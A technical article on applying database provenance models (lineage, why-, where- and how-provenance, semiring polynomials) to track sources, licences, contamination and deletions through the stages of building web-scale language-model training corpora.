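# Formal provenance models for web-scale AI training corpora

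## How a training corpus is made and what has to be tracked

A large language model is a program trained to produce text, and the text it is trained on is its training corpus. For pretraining, the first and longest phase, the corpus contains trillions of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes), most of them from public web pages. Each published page goes through several stages of processing before its tokens reach the model. Any of these stages can alter the page, merge it with others or separate it from the information about where it came from.

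Provenance is a record of which inputs a piece of data came from and how processing combined or changed them. Database researchers have precise models of provenance, but developers of language models mostly keep looser records that vary from stage to stage.

### One page, stage by stage

Suppose a physics lecturer publishes an explanation of the tides on a university website. The footer has a notice for a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that allows reuse on stated terms.

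First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, fetches the tides page. Most corpus builders leave the crawling to Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes a free archive of the web about once a month. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Each entry, called a crawl record, is a copy of one page as fetched at one address at one time. If the crawler visits the tides page in spring and again in autumn, Common Crawl holds two crawl records for it, perhaps with different text.

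Common Crawl offers its data in three formats. WARC files contain the full HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, along with details of the request. WAT files contain response headers, links and other metadata, and WET files contain only plain text. Almost no information about the page has been lost at this stage. Even a WET entry starts with a header giving the address, the date and a digest of the text, and Common Crawl designed the format to point back to the original fetch.

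The next step, text extraction, is the first to lose content. An extractor strips away menus, advertisements and code to leave the main text, and different extractors leave different text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared Common Crawl's ready-made WET text with the output of two extraction tools, Resiliparse and Trafilatura. Models trained on either tool's output had a combined benchmark score at least 2.5 points higher than models trained on the WET text. Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2024), in *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family*, still used WET files for a European multilingual project because they save the work of parsing HTML. The tides page therefore has several possible texts, so a useful record has to name the extraction tool and its version.

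The extraction step in *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, removes headers and footers as noise, which would remove the lecturer's licence notice. Pipelines also tend to lose the publication date. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that existing pipelines do not retain it, and they extract it in *CORTEX* because one of their classifiers needs it. A crawl date is a poor substitute, since a crawler may first fetch a page years after it was written.

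The next step is filtering. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical series of filters, which cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. The developers first removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and then everything that a classifier did not label as English. Each surviving page usually gains a few labels, such as a language, a confidence score and, later, a quality score. The finished corpus does not show which rule removed a page, so that information is lost unless somebody logs it separately. Filters can also work inside a document. Gan and colleagues score each sentence, delete the weak ones and join the rest in their original order, so the result reads as continuous prose although it has gaps.

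Deduplication merges or removes documents whose text is identical or nearly so. The web is full of them, partly because crawlers return to the same sites. *CuraWeb* went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies alone. *Olmo 3* used three passes:

- Exact matching cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents.
- A search for near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion, keeping the most recently crawled document from each cluster.
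- A last pass looked for passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, and removed 14% of the remaining text while leaving at least one occurrence of each passage.

If a homework-help site copied the lecturer's tides page and the crawler reached that site later, the rule of keeping the newest copy leaves a document with the copier's address instead of the lecturer's. The number of copies is also lost. *Olmo 3* accepts this because it regards that number as a weak sign of quality.

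These losses can be avoided. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 26 crawls of German academic websites and reduced 785.8 million extracted web pages to 111.3 million unique texts. For each text, it kept a summary of the crawls, addresses and times at which the text appeared, with links to other versions served from the same address. About a third of the texts appeared in at least two crawls. Most of the processing ran on a single 80-core machine, but the pool was about a fiftieth the size of the one that *Olmo 3* deduplicated, and *RefinedGAW* merged only identical texts. Its records also depend on the extraction stage, because each document identifier is part of a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the exact text that one version of Trafilatura returned. A different extractor, or one extra space, would give the same page a new identifier.

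Developers then combine the remaining text into a training mixture. The *Olmo 3* developers sorted web text into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, trained many small models to estimate good proportions, and then repeated the best material up to seven times while discarding the worst. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, grew from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the mixture. Because FineMath is itself a reprocessed subset of Common Crawl, the tides page could reach the model by two routes if it has enough equations, as two slightly different texts, each repeated a different number of times.

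Models rewrite some pages before training starts. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a regular step in which a model paraphrases sentences, changes tone and corrects inconsistencies. The output is a synthetic document, a training document written wholly or partly by a model, and it may share no sentence with the lecturer's page. Such documents are now common. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists large-scale synthetic data as one of four main sources of its pretraining corpus. In the second training stage of *Olmo 3*, sources that the developers label synthetic supply about 57 of 100 billion tokens. An auditor tracing one of these documents needs the source page, the model that rewrote it and the instructions that model received. A mixture table gives the name of the synthetic dataset, which does not identify any of the three for a particular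 document.

Training splits the documents up once more. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) joins documents end to end, with a separator after each, and slices the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens, so a window can hold the end of one document and the start of another. Ordinary training software also reads the same corpus in a different order when the number of processors changes. *OPEN-1B* removes that dependence by computing the order from a fixed starting number and the corpus's file lists, so an outsider can rebuild the contents of any window.

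### What an auditor asks

An auditor, who may be a regulator, a rights holder or a member of the developer's staff, has four questions about a document in the corpus.

Corpus builders have to track where each text came from. Without that record, nobody can judge how far to trust the text or find it when its author asks to have it removed.

Developers have to track which licences apply to their training data. A licence may forbid commercial use or require credit, and a developer who has lost the terms cannot show that it complied with them.

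One property to track is contamination, the presence in training data of material, such as answers, from a benchmark later used to measure the model. Contamination can produce a score that overstates what the model can do.

**Does it descend from a poisoned source?** Poisoning means planting text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Donaghy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few data points were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.

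Rewriting adds another question, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Brandizzi and colleagues made human authorship a condition for admitting a curated dataset, and advise extra caution with anything created after 2021. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance, transparency and traceability in language models, leaves open who the author of a synthetic text is, listing as candidates the person who wrote the prompt, the makers of the model, and the mix of training data that influenced it. Whether a model wrote the text also affects the other four questions, because a model can pass on proprietary material from its training data to the next model that trains on its output.

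### A corpus as a relation

Three terms from database theory make the stages easier to compare. A relation is a table in which every row has the same columns, and a tuple is one of its rows. A query is an expression that takes one or more relations and returns a new one. For example, the index that Common Crawl publishes through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, is a relation. It has one row per crawled page, with columns for the host, the language, the fetch status and a pointer to the stored page. A user can select all pages in Welsh with a query in SQL, the standard database language, which returns a smaller relation.

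A corpus can be modeled as a relation with one row per document, and the stages that produce it resemble queries. A filter returns the rows that meet a condition. Exact deduplication groups rows with the same text and returns one row per group. Mixing combines several relations into one. Strictly, a relation is a set and doesn't record how many times a row occurs, so a document that the mixture repeats seven times needs a count stored with its row.

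Few developers work this way in practice. Liang and colleagues observe that training data often comes from ad hoc scripts, and that the dedicated tools they examined, Data-Juicer and NeMo Curator, store data in files rather than a database. Rewriting such scripts as queries takes extra work.

### Coarse and fine, during and after

A coarse provenance record links whole datasets, such as FineMath to its source, Common Crawl, while a fine one links single documents, such as a text to the two crawl records it came from. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish six levels, from coarsest to finest: the open web, datasets, documents, chunks, sentences and tokens.

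Licence records can be too coarse to show which documents in a corpus are free to use. The format in which Brandizzi and colleagues store a document has fields for an identifier, address, title, download date, language and language score, but not for a licence. They tracked licences per dataset, across 75 curated datasets, and found 52% permissive and 44% restrictive. About one dataset in seven drew on several sources under different terms, and they filed each of those under its most restrictive licence. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't preserve the terms of the individual documents. For some datasets they could not determine the licence. A document's origin can be just as hard to recover. When Idahl and colleagues compared the addresses in their corpus with those in others, they had to leave out German Commons, a large collection of German text, because it contains no document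 addresses.

It also matters when a provenance record is made. Idahl and colleagues' history of copies is a by-product of deduplication. The *Olmo 3* developers describe their released data mixtures as reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, and the mixtures include every document that contributed at least one token. A careful reconstruction may well be right, but checking it requires a record made during the training run.

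The risk grows when nobody recorded the processing steps. Hohensinner and colleagues describe DATALORE, a system by Lou and colleagues that uses a language model to propose the undocumented steps between two versions of a table. It accepts the proposed steps if they turn the old version into the new one. Different sequences of steps can pass that test, since filtering a table and then sorting it gives the same result as sorting it first. And if a later step erased the effects of an earlier one, the two versions contain no evidence of the earlier step.

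### What the word "provenance" covers

People in the field use the terms "provenance" and "lineage" loosely. Hohensinner and colleagues' survey of 95 publications, which appeared in January 2026, opens its discussion with a definition from earlier work, in which provenance is "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". That definition includes processing, but the survey's own definition limits provenance to the origin and creation of data sources and uses lineage for their transformation over the whole life cycle. Hohensinner and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat the two terms as synonyms. Database theorists use lineage in yet another sense, to mean the set of inputs that contributed to an output, without the steps that produced it.

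In discussing models, the survey also uses "provenance" to mean tracing a generated token back through the model's weights to the training data behind it. Even a perfect record of the corpus would not settle this question of influence. It could show that the tides page was in the training data, and in which windows, but not that the page had any effect on a particular answer. The survey similarly quotes a definition of traceability that concerns tracking access and changes to data, then extends the term to the model's inner workings.

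The survey does not draw on the formal models. Why-, where- and how-provenance appear in neither its text nor its 133 references. These are database accounts of which inputs suffice for an output, where the output's parts came from and how they combined. Semirings, the algebra behind how-provenance, are also absent. This is partly because the survey covered work from 2016 to March 2025 that mentioned language models, and a paper on database theory would rarely meet those criteria. The survey does cite general surveys of data provenance as background. Among the works it reviews, the closest to a formal treatment is a system by Song, Alter and Jagadish, which describes changes to a dataset in a structured transformation language and stores the description with the data.

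## Choosing a provenance model: lineage, why, where and how

The formal models missing from Hohensinner and colleagues' survey grew out of work on data warehouses, databases that collect and summarise records from many other databases. Someone who sees an odd figure in a summary wants to find the source rows behind it. Cui and Widom's *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* formalises this problem as finding the set of source items that produced a given summary item. That set is the item's lineage. Later work takes the definition of lineage from *Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment* (Cui, Widom and Wiener, 2000).

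*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance identifies the source data that influenced whether an output exists, and where-provenance identifies the places its contents came from. In *Provenance Semirings* (2007), Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen used algebra to record how the sources combined. They were working on ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between independent databases. Their workshop slides from that year list two needs behind the work, both shared by anyone auditing a training corpus: deciding which data to trust, and carrying a deletion in one database through to the others.

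### An example corpus

No published system appears to keep records of this kind for a whole pretraining corpus. The annotations below come from applying the published rules by hand to a small invented one. It has six inputs, each with a letter as its source variable:

- a, an encyclopedia article
- b, a mirror site's copy of the article, with identical text
- c, a government page
- d, a forum page with a stranger's comment
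- e, a blog post that quotes a benchmark question and its answer
- m, a language model

Deduplication merges a and b into one document, x. The model m reads d and e together and writes one new document, w. Pages c, d and e also go into the corpus unchanged, so the finished corpus contains x, c, d, e and w. Giving the model its own letter is optional but useful, because an auditor may later want to know everything that m helped produce.

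### Four records of x and w

For a single operation, Cui and colleagues define the lineage of an output row as the largest set of input rows that produces exactly that row, provided the operation still returns something when any one row in the set replaces all the set's rows from the same table. Merging pages a and b gives x, and either page alone would also give x, so the lineage of x is {a, b}. The lineage of w is {m, d, e}.

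Why-provenance records separately each set of inputs that is enough to produce the output, called a witness. The six inputs have 64 subsets, and the 48 that contain a or b are all witnesses for x, though most of them include something irrelevant. Buneman and colleagues therefore keep only the witnesses that follow from how the query constructs its output, a collection they call the witness basis. For x it is {{a}, {b}}, and for w it is {{m, d, e}}. In *Provenance in Databases*, which puts all four models into one notation, Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) proved that every witness contains a member of the basis, so the basis is enough to reconstruct the full set of witnesses.

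Where-provenance traces individual cells, meaning one column of one row. The text cell of x has two origins, the text cells of a and b. If the pipeline keeps only the mirror's address, the address cell of x has one origin, the address cell of b. The record for w may well be empty, because where-provenance follows copying, and a model that generates new sentences has copied nothing. If w repeats the benchmark answer word for word, a record of individual passages would point to e, but the published definition only covers whole cells.

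How-provenance is an expression, called a provenance polynomial, that records how inputs combined to produce an output. Green and colleagues write + where either input would do and · where the output needed both. Green and Tannen, in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, describe these as alternative and joint use of data. The polynomial for output x is a + b, because either input is enough, and the polynomial for w is m·d·e, because w depends on all three inputs.

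| Model | Record for x | Record for w |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {a, b} | {m, d, e} |
| Why-provenance | {{a}, {b}} | {{m, d, e}} |
| Where-provenance of the text | text of a, text of b | none, if the wording is new |
| How-provenance | a + b | m·d·e |

In this corpus an auditor could work out the polynomials from the why-provenance, but not once pages repeat. If the crawler fetched the encyclopedia article three times and the pipeline gave all three fetches the same variable, the polynomial for x would be 3a + b, while its why-provenance would still be {{a}, {b}}. Polynomials also record that a query used the same input twice. One row in Green and colleagues' example has the polynomial 2r² + r·s because the query can derive it in three ways, two that use the input r twice and one that uses r and s together.

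### The rules of the algebra

The values that annotate documents have to obey some rules if adding and multiplying them is to make sense. A semiring is a set of values with a 0, a 1, an addition and a multiplication that satisfy these laws (strictly, they define a commutative semiring, the kind that provenance uses):

- The order and grouping of terms make no difference, in sums or in products.
- Adding 0 changes nothing, and neither does multiplying by 1.
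- Multiplication distributes over addition, so k·(l + n) = k·l + k·n.
- Anything multiplied by 0 is 0.

A document that is not in the corpus has the annotation 0. A document that is in the corpus but depends on no recorded source, such as a notice inserted by the pipeline, has the annotation 1. As an example of distribution, suppose the model m also generates a document from the encyclopedia article and the forum page. If deduplication merges the two copies of the article before the model runs, the annotation is (a + b)·m·d. If the model runs on each copy and deduplication then merges the two identical outputs, the annotation is a·m·d + b·m·d. These are equal by the third law, so the record does not show which step ran first.

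Green and colleagues chose the semiring laws to match identities that database engines rely on, for instance that unions can happen in any order and that joining with a union is the same as taking the union of two joins. These identities hold for annotated relations if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring. The laws do not include a + a = a or a·a = a, because both fail when a database counts copies, and Green and colleagues wanted to cover counting. Corpus builders also need to count copies, since training mixtures repeat documents.

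### One computation, many questions

A filter in a query multiplies each row's annotation by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. Merging identical rows adds their annotations, and joining rows from two tables multiplies them. A query that uses only these operations and column renaming is called a positive query. Subtracting one table from another or computing totals requires extensions of the theory.

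We can answer different questions with the same steps by changing the semiring. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) lists several semirings, including one for security clearances, in which + takes the lower of two levels and · takes the higher. In its example, a query on a table of an intelligence agency's staff finds the cities where at least two people work. Paris has three employees, whose records are confidential, top secret and restricted. Any two of these records put Paris in the answer, and seeing both requires the higher of their two clearances. The confidential and restricted records form the pair that requires the lowest clearance, so a reader with confidential clearance may learn that Paris is in the answer.

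The same arithmetic works on the example corpus, with invented values:

| Semiring | + | · | Values put in | x = a + b | w = m·d·e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | or | and | d is false, the rest true | true | false |
| Counting | sum | product | a is 3, e is 2, the rest 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ordered scale of risk | lower | higher | a and m low, b and e medium, d high | low | high |
| Tropical (least effort) | smaller | sum | hours to check: a 2, b 5, m 1, d 3, e 1 | 2 | 5 |

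A builder can fill in this table by running the pipeline once instead of four times, using letters as annotations, keeping the resulting polynomials, and substituting values for the letters afterwards. Two results of Green and colleagues guarantee that this gives the right answer.

A semiring homomorphism is a map from one semiring to another that sends 0 to 0, 1 to 1, sums to sums and products to products. Once every source variable has a value in some semiring, exactly one homomorphism from the polynomials to that semiring agrees with those values. It replaces each variable with its value and evaluates the polynomial in that semiring.

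The second result is that evaluation commutes with positive queries: h(q(R)) = q(h(R)), where R is the annotated relation, q the query and h the homomorphism. A positive query only adds and multiplies annotations, and h preserves both operations, so applying h before or after the query gives the same values. In Green and colleagues' example, with five copies of r and one of s, 2r² + r·s comes to 55, which is the number of copies the query returns when it runs directly on the table with those counts. A corpus builder can therefore put a trust rating that nobody had thought of at crawl time into the old polynomials years later.

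Lineage and why-provenance are also semirings, so both can be derived from the polynomial. Green (2009), in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations*, shows the steps for the same row. Dropping the coefficient from 2r² + r·s leaves r² + r·s, dropping the exponent gives the why-provenance {{r}, {r, s}}, and merging the inner sets gives the lineage {r, s}. Each step permanently discards information. Lineage uses set union for both + and ·, and it needs a special mark for an absent document because the empty set already represents a document that is present but has no recorded source.

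No semiring can reproduce where-provenance, as Cheney and colleagues proved with an example of the following kind. If a page's title and first line are both "Tides", stored in two columns, a processing step that swaps the columns outputs an identical row. A semiring annotation belongs to the row as a whole, so the swap leaves it unchanged whichever semiring is in use. The where-provenance does change, because the title now comes from the cell that held the first line. Cheney and colleagues did find a weaker link between the models, which is that every cell in the where-provenance lies in a row that belongs to the lineage.

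### The deletion test

The deletion test sets a source's variable to zero to see which outputs would disappear without that source. If the encyclopedia article is deleted, x becomes 0 + b = b, so the document remains. If the forum page is deleted, w becomes m·0·e = 0, so the document disappears.

The operations in a polynomial matter when a source is removed. Suppose a document y prints the article and the mirror's copy side by side, so its polynomial is a·b. It has the same lineage as x, {a, b}, but removing a eliminates y and leaves x, which still has support from b. An auditor with only the lineage would have to treat the two documents alike, either discarding x despite its remaining support or keeping y without any.

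Green and colleagues make this argument with two rows that have the same lineage, {r, s}, but different polynomials, 2r² + r·s and 2s² + r·s. (Their paper uses "why-provenance" for what others call lineage.) If s is untrustworthy, the query can still derive the first row from r alone, but it cannot derive the second.

Setting a variable to zero is an ordinary substitution, so for a positive query the test gives the same result as a rerun without that input. In the example corpus, this covers the merging of a and b but doesn't fully cover the model m. If m ran again without the forum page, it would presumably produce a document different from w, based on the blog post alone. The test shows that the recorded derivation of w no longer holds, but it doesn't show what m would produce instead.

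The choice of source variables also limits what the test can show. Here a and b stand for the two pages the crawler fetched and are treated as independent, although the mirror copied the encyclopedia. A record that included this copying would replace b with a·s, where s is the mirror site. Then x would become a + a·s, and setting a to zero would remove it. In the shallower record, x survives the removal of a, even if it contains a sentence that somebody planted in the encyclopedia before the mirror copied it. An auditor who suspects a should also set every known copy of it to zero.

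The reverse problem is choosing which sources to remove to get rid of a given document. Removing any one of m, d and e would remove w, but removing d also takes the forum page out of the corpus, while removing m takes out only w. The options are easy to check in this example. In general, according to results that Cheney and colleagues review, finding the smallest set of sources to remove is NP-hard (no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows) for queries that combine joins with unions or with projections, which drop columns. For the same queries, deciding whether some removal would spare every other document is also NP-hard. The deletion test itself takes little compute, since it only evaluates an expression.

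### When two equivalent scripts leave different records

There is a known weakness in all four models. Two queries that always return the same rows can give those rows different provenance.

Suppose the pool contains a second page, g, from the same government site as c, and an engineer adds a step that keeps every page whose site has at least one page in the pool. The step is pointless, since every page qualifies. If the engineer writes it as a join of the page table with itself, matching on the site name, it returns the same pages as before, but the record for c changes:

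| Model | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {c} | {c, g} |
| Why-provenance | {{c}} | {{c}, {c, g}} |
| Where-provenance of the site name | site cell of c | site cells of c and g |
| How-provenance | c | c² + c·g |

Cui and colleagues proved that equivalent queries give the same lineage if they only filter, project and join, and never use a table twice. Cheney and colleagues showed that this guarantee fails when a query repeats a table, as it does here.

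How-provenance is less sensitive to query rewriting than the table suggests. The two scripts are equivalent only if we ignore duplicates. If we count copies, the join returns c twice, once for its match with itself and once for its match with g, so the engineer has changed the output. Glavic and Miller, in *Reexamining Some Holy Grails of Data Provenance*, point out that how-provenance is the same for any two queries that are equivalent when copies are counted. A builder who tracks copies can therefore rewrite a positive query without changing the polynomials, as long as the counts stay the same.

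Why-provenance can be fixed by keeping only minimal witnesses, which means removing every witness that contains another. In the example, {c, g} contains {c}, so {{c}, {c, g}} reduces back to {{c}}. Cheney and colleagues proved that equivalent positive queries always have the same minimal witnesses. Green gives an equivalent description by reading + as "or" and · as "and", so that "c, or c and g" is true exactly when c is. Minimal witnesses are enough for the deletion test because it checks only whether a document is still there, and c is still there without g under either script.

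Minimal witnesses leave out inputs that were used but not needed. The longer script read g, but the shortened record doesn't show it. Or suppose that the model m was asked to tidy up the encyclopedia article and returned it unchanged. The polynomial for that text would be a + a·m and the minimal witness would be {a}, so the record would omit m. That is correct for determining whether the text survives the removal of m, since the text doesn't need the model, but it is an omission for an auditor who wants a list of everything m touched.

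Where-provenance can also be made independent of how a query is written, but the remedy is poor. DBNotes, a system for managing notes attached to database cells, has a mode that combines the where-provenance of every query equivalent to the one that ran. Glavic and Miller object that this includes cells from rows the query never used, simply because they hold the same value in the same column. In a corpus with a licence column, the licence of the government page would trace back to every page with the same licence. If the query language allows unions, as any pipeline's must, the provenance can also include matching values in other tables.

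Glavic and Miller question whether a record should be independent of how the script is written. They conclude that this depends on the record's purpose, and that such independence is a poor fit for models of how data flowed through a query. Database engines rearrange queries before running them, so a record can differ from what the machine did, but Glavic and Miller consider it reasonable to record the query as written. This is sound advice for a training corpus, because the auditor is examining the pipeline that somebody actually ran. The polynomial should therefore come with the version of the script behind it, and minimal witnesses can wait until the auditor asks about survival.

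### Which model for which question

Lineage is usually enough to find out where a document came from. It also works better than the deletion test when an author asks for a text to be removed. If the author of the encyclopedia article makes that request, the deletion test misses x because x survives the deletion of a. Lineage finds x, which is still the author's text. Where-provenance is needed when the request concerns a passage inside a longer document.

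Tracking licences requires distinguishing + from ·. If the builder may rely on either copy, x has to satisfy only the terms of a or those of b, while w has to satisfy the terms of m, d and e together. Lineage would apply the terms of both copies to x, much as Brandizzi and colleagues classified each mixed dataset under its most restrictive licence. If the terms fit on an ordered scale from permissive to restrictive, minimal witnesses are enough, because "lower" and "higher" give the same result with or without the redundant witnesses.

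Lineage is the right model for detecting contamination. It flags w because e is among its sources, whereas where-provenance would miss w if the model had paraphrased the benchmark answer. Someone still has to read w to check whether the answer survived the rewriting. Counting the routes by which the answer entered the corpus requires the coefficients of how-provenance.

Investigating a suspected poisoning calls for records of both lineage and minimal witnesses. Lineage gives the list of documents to inspect. The deletion test then uses the minimal witnesses to identify which of those documents would not be in the corpus without the suspect source.

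The models differ in how much storage they need. If a document joins ten passages, each of which the pipeline found on five pages, its lineage is a list of 50 pages. Its why-provenance has a minimal witness for every way of choosing one page per passage, or 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 witnesses. The polynomial has as many terms when multiplied out, but it can also be written as a product of ten sums of five variables each. Senellart (2024), in *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory*, warns that multiplying out can make expressions exponentially large, and recommends storing them as circuits, in which documents share common parts. Where-provenance needs a set of origins for every cell, or for every passage if cells are too coarse, and these sets cannot be derived from the polynomial.

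*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an extension to the PostgreSQL database system that keeps how-provenance as circuits. The measured overhead on multi-gigabyte databases was around two to three times the plain query's running time overall, though it varied between queries. That is encouraging, but a single Common Crawl archive is far larger than these databases, and the ad hoc scripts behind many corpora contain no query for such an extension to rewrite.

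A builder who can store only one provenance record should keep the polynomial in unexpanded form. Lineage, why-provenance and minimal witnesses can all be derived from it, but none of them holds enough information to reconstruct it. If the polynomial is too large to store, lineage is a smaller alternative, but it treats every merged duplicate as though it needed all its copies.

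## Writing the pipeline as annotated operations

The polynomials a + b and m·d·e cover a merge and a rewrite. A real pipeline has many more steps, and each needs a rule for computing its output's annotation from those of its inputs. Database researchers have worked out such rules for queries, and the rules below are adapted by hand from theirs for corpus pipelines.

### Merging, mixing, repeating and packing

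Exact deduplication adds the annotations of the copies it merges, which is how x gets a + b. In Green and colleagues' original model, a relation holds each row only once, so combining two sources also merges their identical rows. Sen and colleagues designed ProvSQL to follow SQL instead, so a table can hold the same row several times, each time with its own annotation. Combining two tables then leaves the annotations unchanged, and they are added only when a query removes duplicates. ProvSQL's approach suits corpora better because builders often pool their sources first and deduplicate in a separate step.

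Repetition multiplies an annotation by a whole number. If the mixture uses x twice, the two copies together have the annotation 2a + 2b. The multiplier has to be stored per document, with 0 for documents that the sampling left out, because a single whole number per source can't produce totals like those in the *Olmo 3* mixture. There, a collection of GitHub code went from 167 million documents to 526 million, an average of 3.15 copies each, while the encyclopedia pages fell from 6.67 million to 4.24 million.

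The polynomial 2a + 2b counts the routes by which x reaches the mixture. With a and b both set to 1, it equals 4, because the mixture contains two copies of x and each has two routes. Counting copies instead requires a further operation, δ, which Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) introduced in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*. It maps 0 to 0 and any sum of 1s to 1. So 2·δ(a + b) equals 2, even if the encyclopedia article disappears and only the mirror's copy is left.

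Packing, which joins documents into fixed-length training windows, is joint use, so a window with the end of x and the start of the government page c has the annotation (a + b)·c. This annotation describes the window's contents exactly, but deletion tests should use the annotations from before packing. Setting c to zero removes the whole window, although without c the model would still train on x, next to some other document. Removing c would also shift every later document forward in the stream, which would change windows whose annotations don't contain c.

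### Text extraction and the two halves of the forum page

Text extraction is mostly copying, so where-provenance fits it well. Each passage in the output gets a pointer to the crawl record and position from which the extractor copied it.

Later cleaning mostly keeps these pointers valid. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Portuguese corpus built from 411 terabytes of Portugal's national web archive. After extraction, the pipeline deletes lines with fewer than ten letters and keeps one instance of any line that a page repeats. On a test collection, these two steps raised the number of documents that passed the later filters from 9.19 million to 10.94 million. Every remaining line is still copied from the page. But the pipeline also repairs character encoding and redacts email addresses and phone numbers. The replacement characters have no origin on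 the page, so a where-provenance record can only mark them as edits.

The forum page d shows why passages matter. Suppose it consists of an article, d1, and a stranger's comment, d2. With one letter for the page, the synthetic document w has the annotation m·d·e whether or not the comment ever reached the model. With two letters the cases differ:

- If the extractor dropped the comment before the model read the page, w is m·d1·e.
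- If the extractor kept it, w is m·d1·d2·e.

An auditor who distrusts the stranger can set d2 to zero, which removes w only in the second case. With a page-level record, the same auditor has to set d to zero, which removes the article and w along with the comment.

The forum page should be stored as two rows in order, one per passage. Writing it as the product d1·d2 would bring back the problem with packed windows, because removing the comment would also delete the article. The product is right for the step where the model processes both passages together.

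Some corpora already have identifiers at this level. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for scanned books, identifies each paragraph by the volume's barcode and the paragraph's position. For compactness, it also numbers the paragraphs, in a format that allows about 4.29 billion of them. *Olmo 3* has 9.7 billion web documents after deduplication, so passage-level identifiers for a web corpus would need longer numbers and more storage.

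### Near-duplicates

Most pipelines find near-copies with a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words or characters, called shingles, and defines the similarity of two documents as the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the method reduces each document to a short list of hash values, cuts the list into B bands of R values, and compares only documents that agree on a whole band. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, give the standard formula for the chance that a pair with similarity J agrees on at least one band:

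1 − (1 − J^R)^B

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight values, which gives a pair with similarity 0.8 a 92% chance of being compared and a pair with similarity 0.7 a 56% chance. The choice of hash functions therefore partly determines which near-copies are compared.

Near-duplication is also not transitive. Suppose three pages have ten shingles each, numbered 1 to 10 on page p, 2 to 11 on page q and 3 to 12 on page r. Pages p and q share nine of eleven shingles, a similarity of 0.82, and so do q and r. Pages p and r share eight of twelve, or 0.67. At a threshold of 0.8, q matches both p and r, but p and r don't match each other. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, gives the example of a video in which each frame nearly duplicates the next, but the first and last frames may look nothing alike.

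Many pipelines treat the relation as transitive anyway. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) put all pages connected by a chain of matches into one cluster and keep only one page from it, so a single false match is enough to join two unrelated clusters. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites a similar, older warning from Gu and colleagues, who worked on matching database records. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes duplicates pair by pair and allows some false matches in exchange for speed.

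Pipelines also differ in which page they keep. *SomaliWeb v1* keeps the longest, the Beam developers rank pages by source and quality, and Datatrove, the library that Vinagre and colleagues adapted, picks one at random by default.

The choice matters because the texts differ. Suppose the mirror site had changed one sentence, so that b is only a near-copy of a, and the pipeline keeps a. If the record for x is a + b, setting a to zero leaves b, and the document appears to survive, but its text now contains the mirror's changed sentence. An accurate record lists the two texts as separate possible documents. The text of a is in the corpus if a is present, and the text of b is in the corpus if b is present and a is not.

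The annotations for deduplication need a "not", which the algebra of + and · can't express. Removing an input can add an output, which never happens in a positive query. For example, if p matches q and q matches r, but p doesn't match r, a pipeline that clusters by chains puts all three in one cluster. If it ranks them in the order p, r, q, it keeps only p. Without q, nothing links p to r, so the pipeline keeps r as well. The annotation of r is therefore "r, and not both p and q".

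PUFFER, the deduplication system that Yang and colleagues built for corpora that keep growing, uses a simpler rule. Within one release of data, it keeps a page only if no earlier page shares a band with it. It does not follow chains of matches, partly because common boilerplate would link huge numbers of pages. The annotation of a page is then "this page, and none of its earlier matches". PUFFER also tags its index by dataset, so an operator can later withdraw a dataset from the index. Yang and colleagues point out that withdrawing a dataset does not restore the documents that the pipeline rejected because of it. Restoring them requires reprocessing the affected releases, and the result can depend on the order in which the releases arrived.

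In practice, a builder can avoid the algebra by keeping the rejected copies, or at least a list of them. Vinagre and colleagues' version of Datatrove can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster's identifier and size. *Institutional Books* also labels duplicate paragraphs with a cluster identifier. When a page has to be removed, a builder can use these labels to choose a new representative from the same cluster. The builder also needs the list of matching pairs to check whether the cluster would have stayed connected without the removed page.

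### Blocklists, test items and subtraction

A blocklist removes pages whose addresses appear on it, and decontamination removes documents that match a test item. Either step is an ordinary filter if its list is fixed. To find out what a different list would have removed, an auditor has to treat the list as an input. Suppose blog post e quotes a benchmark question, and let t stand for that question's entry on the removal list. Then e belongs in the corpus only if t is not on the list, and again + and · cannot express the "not".

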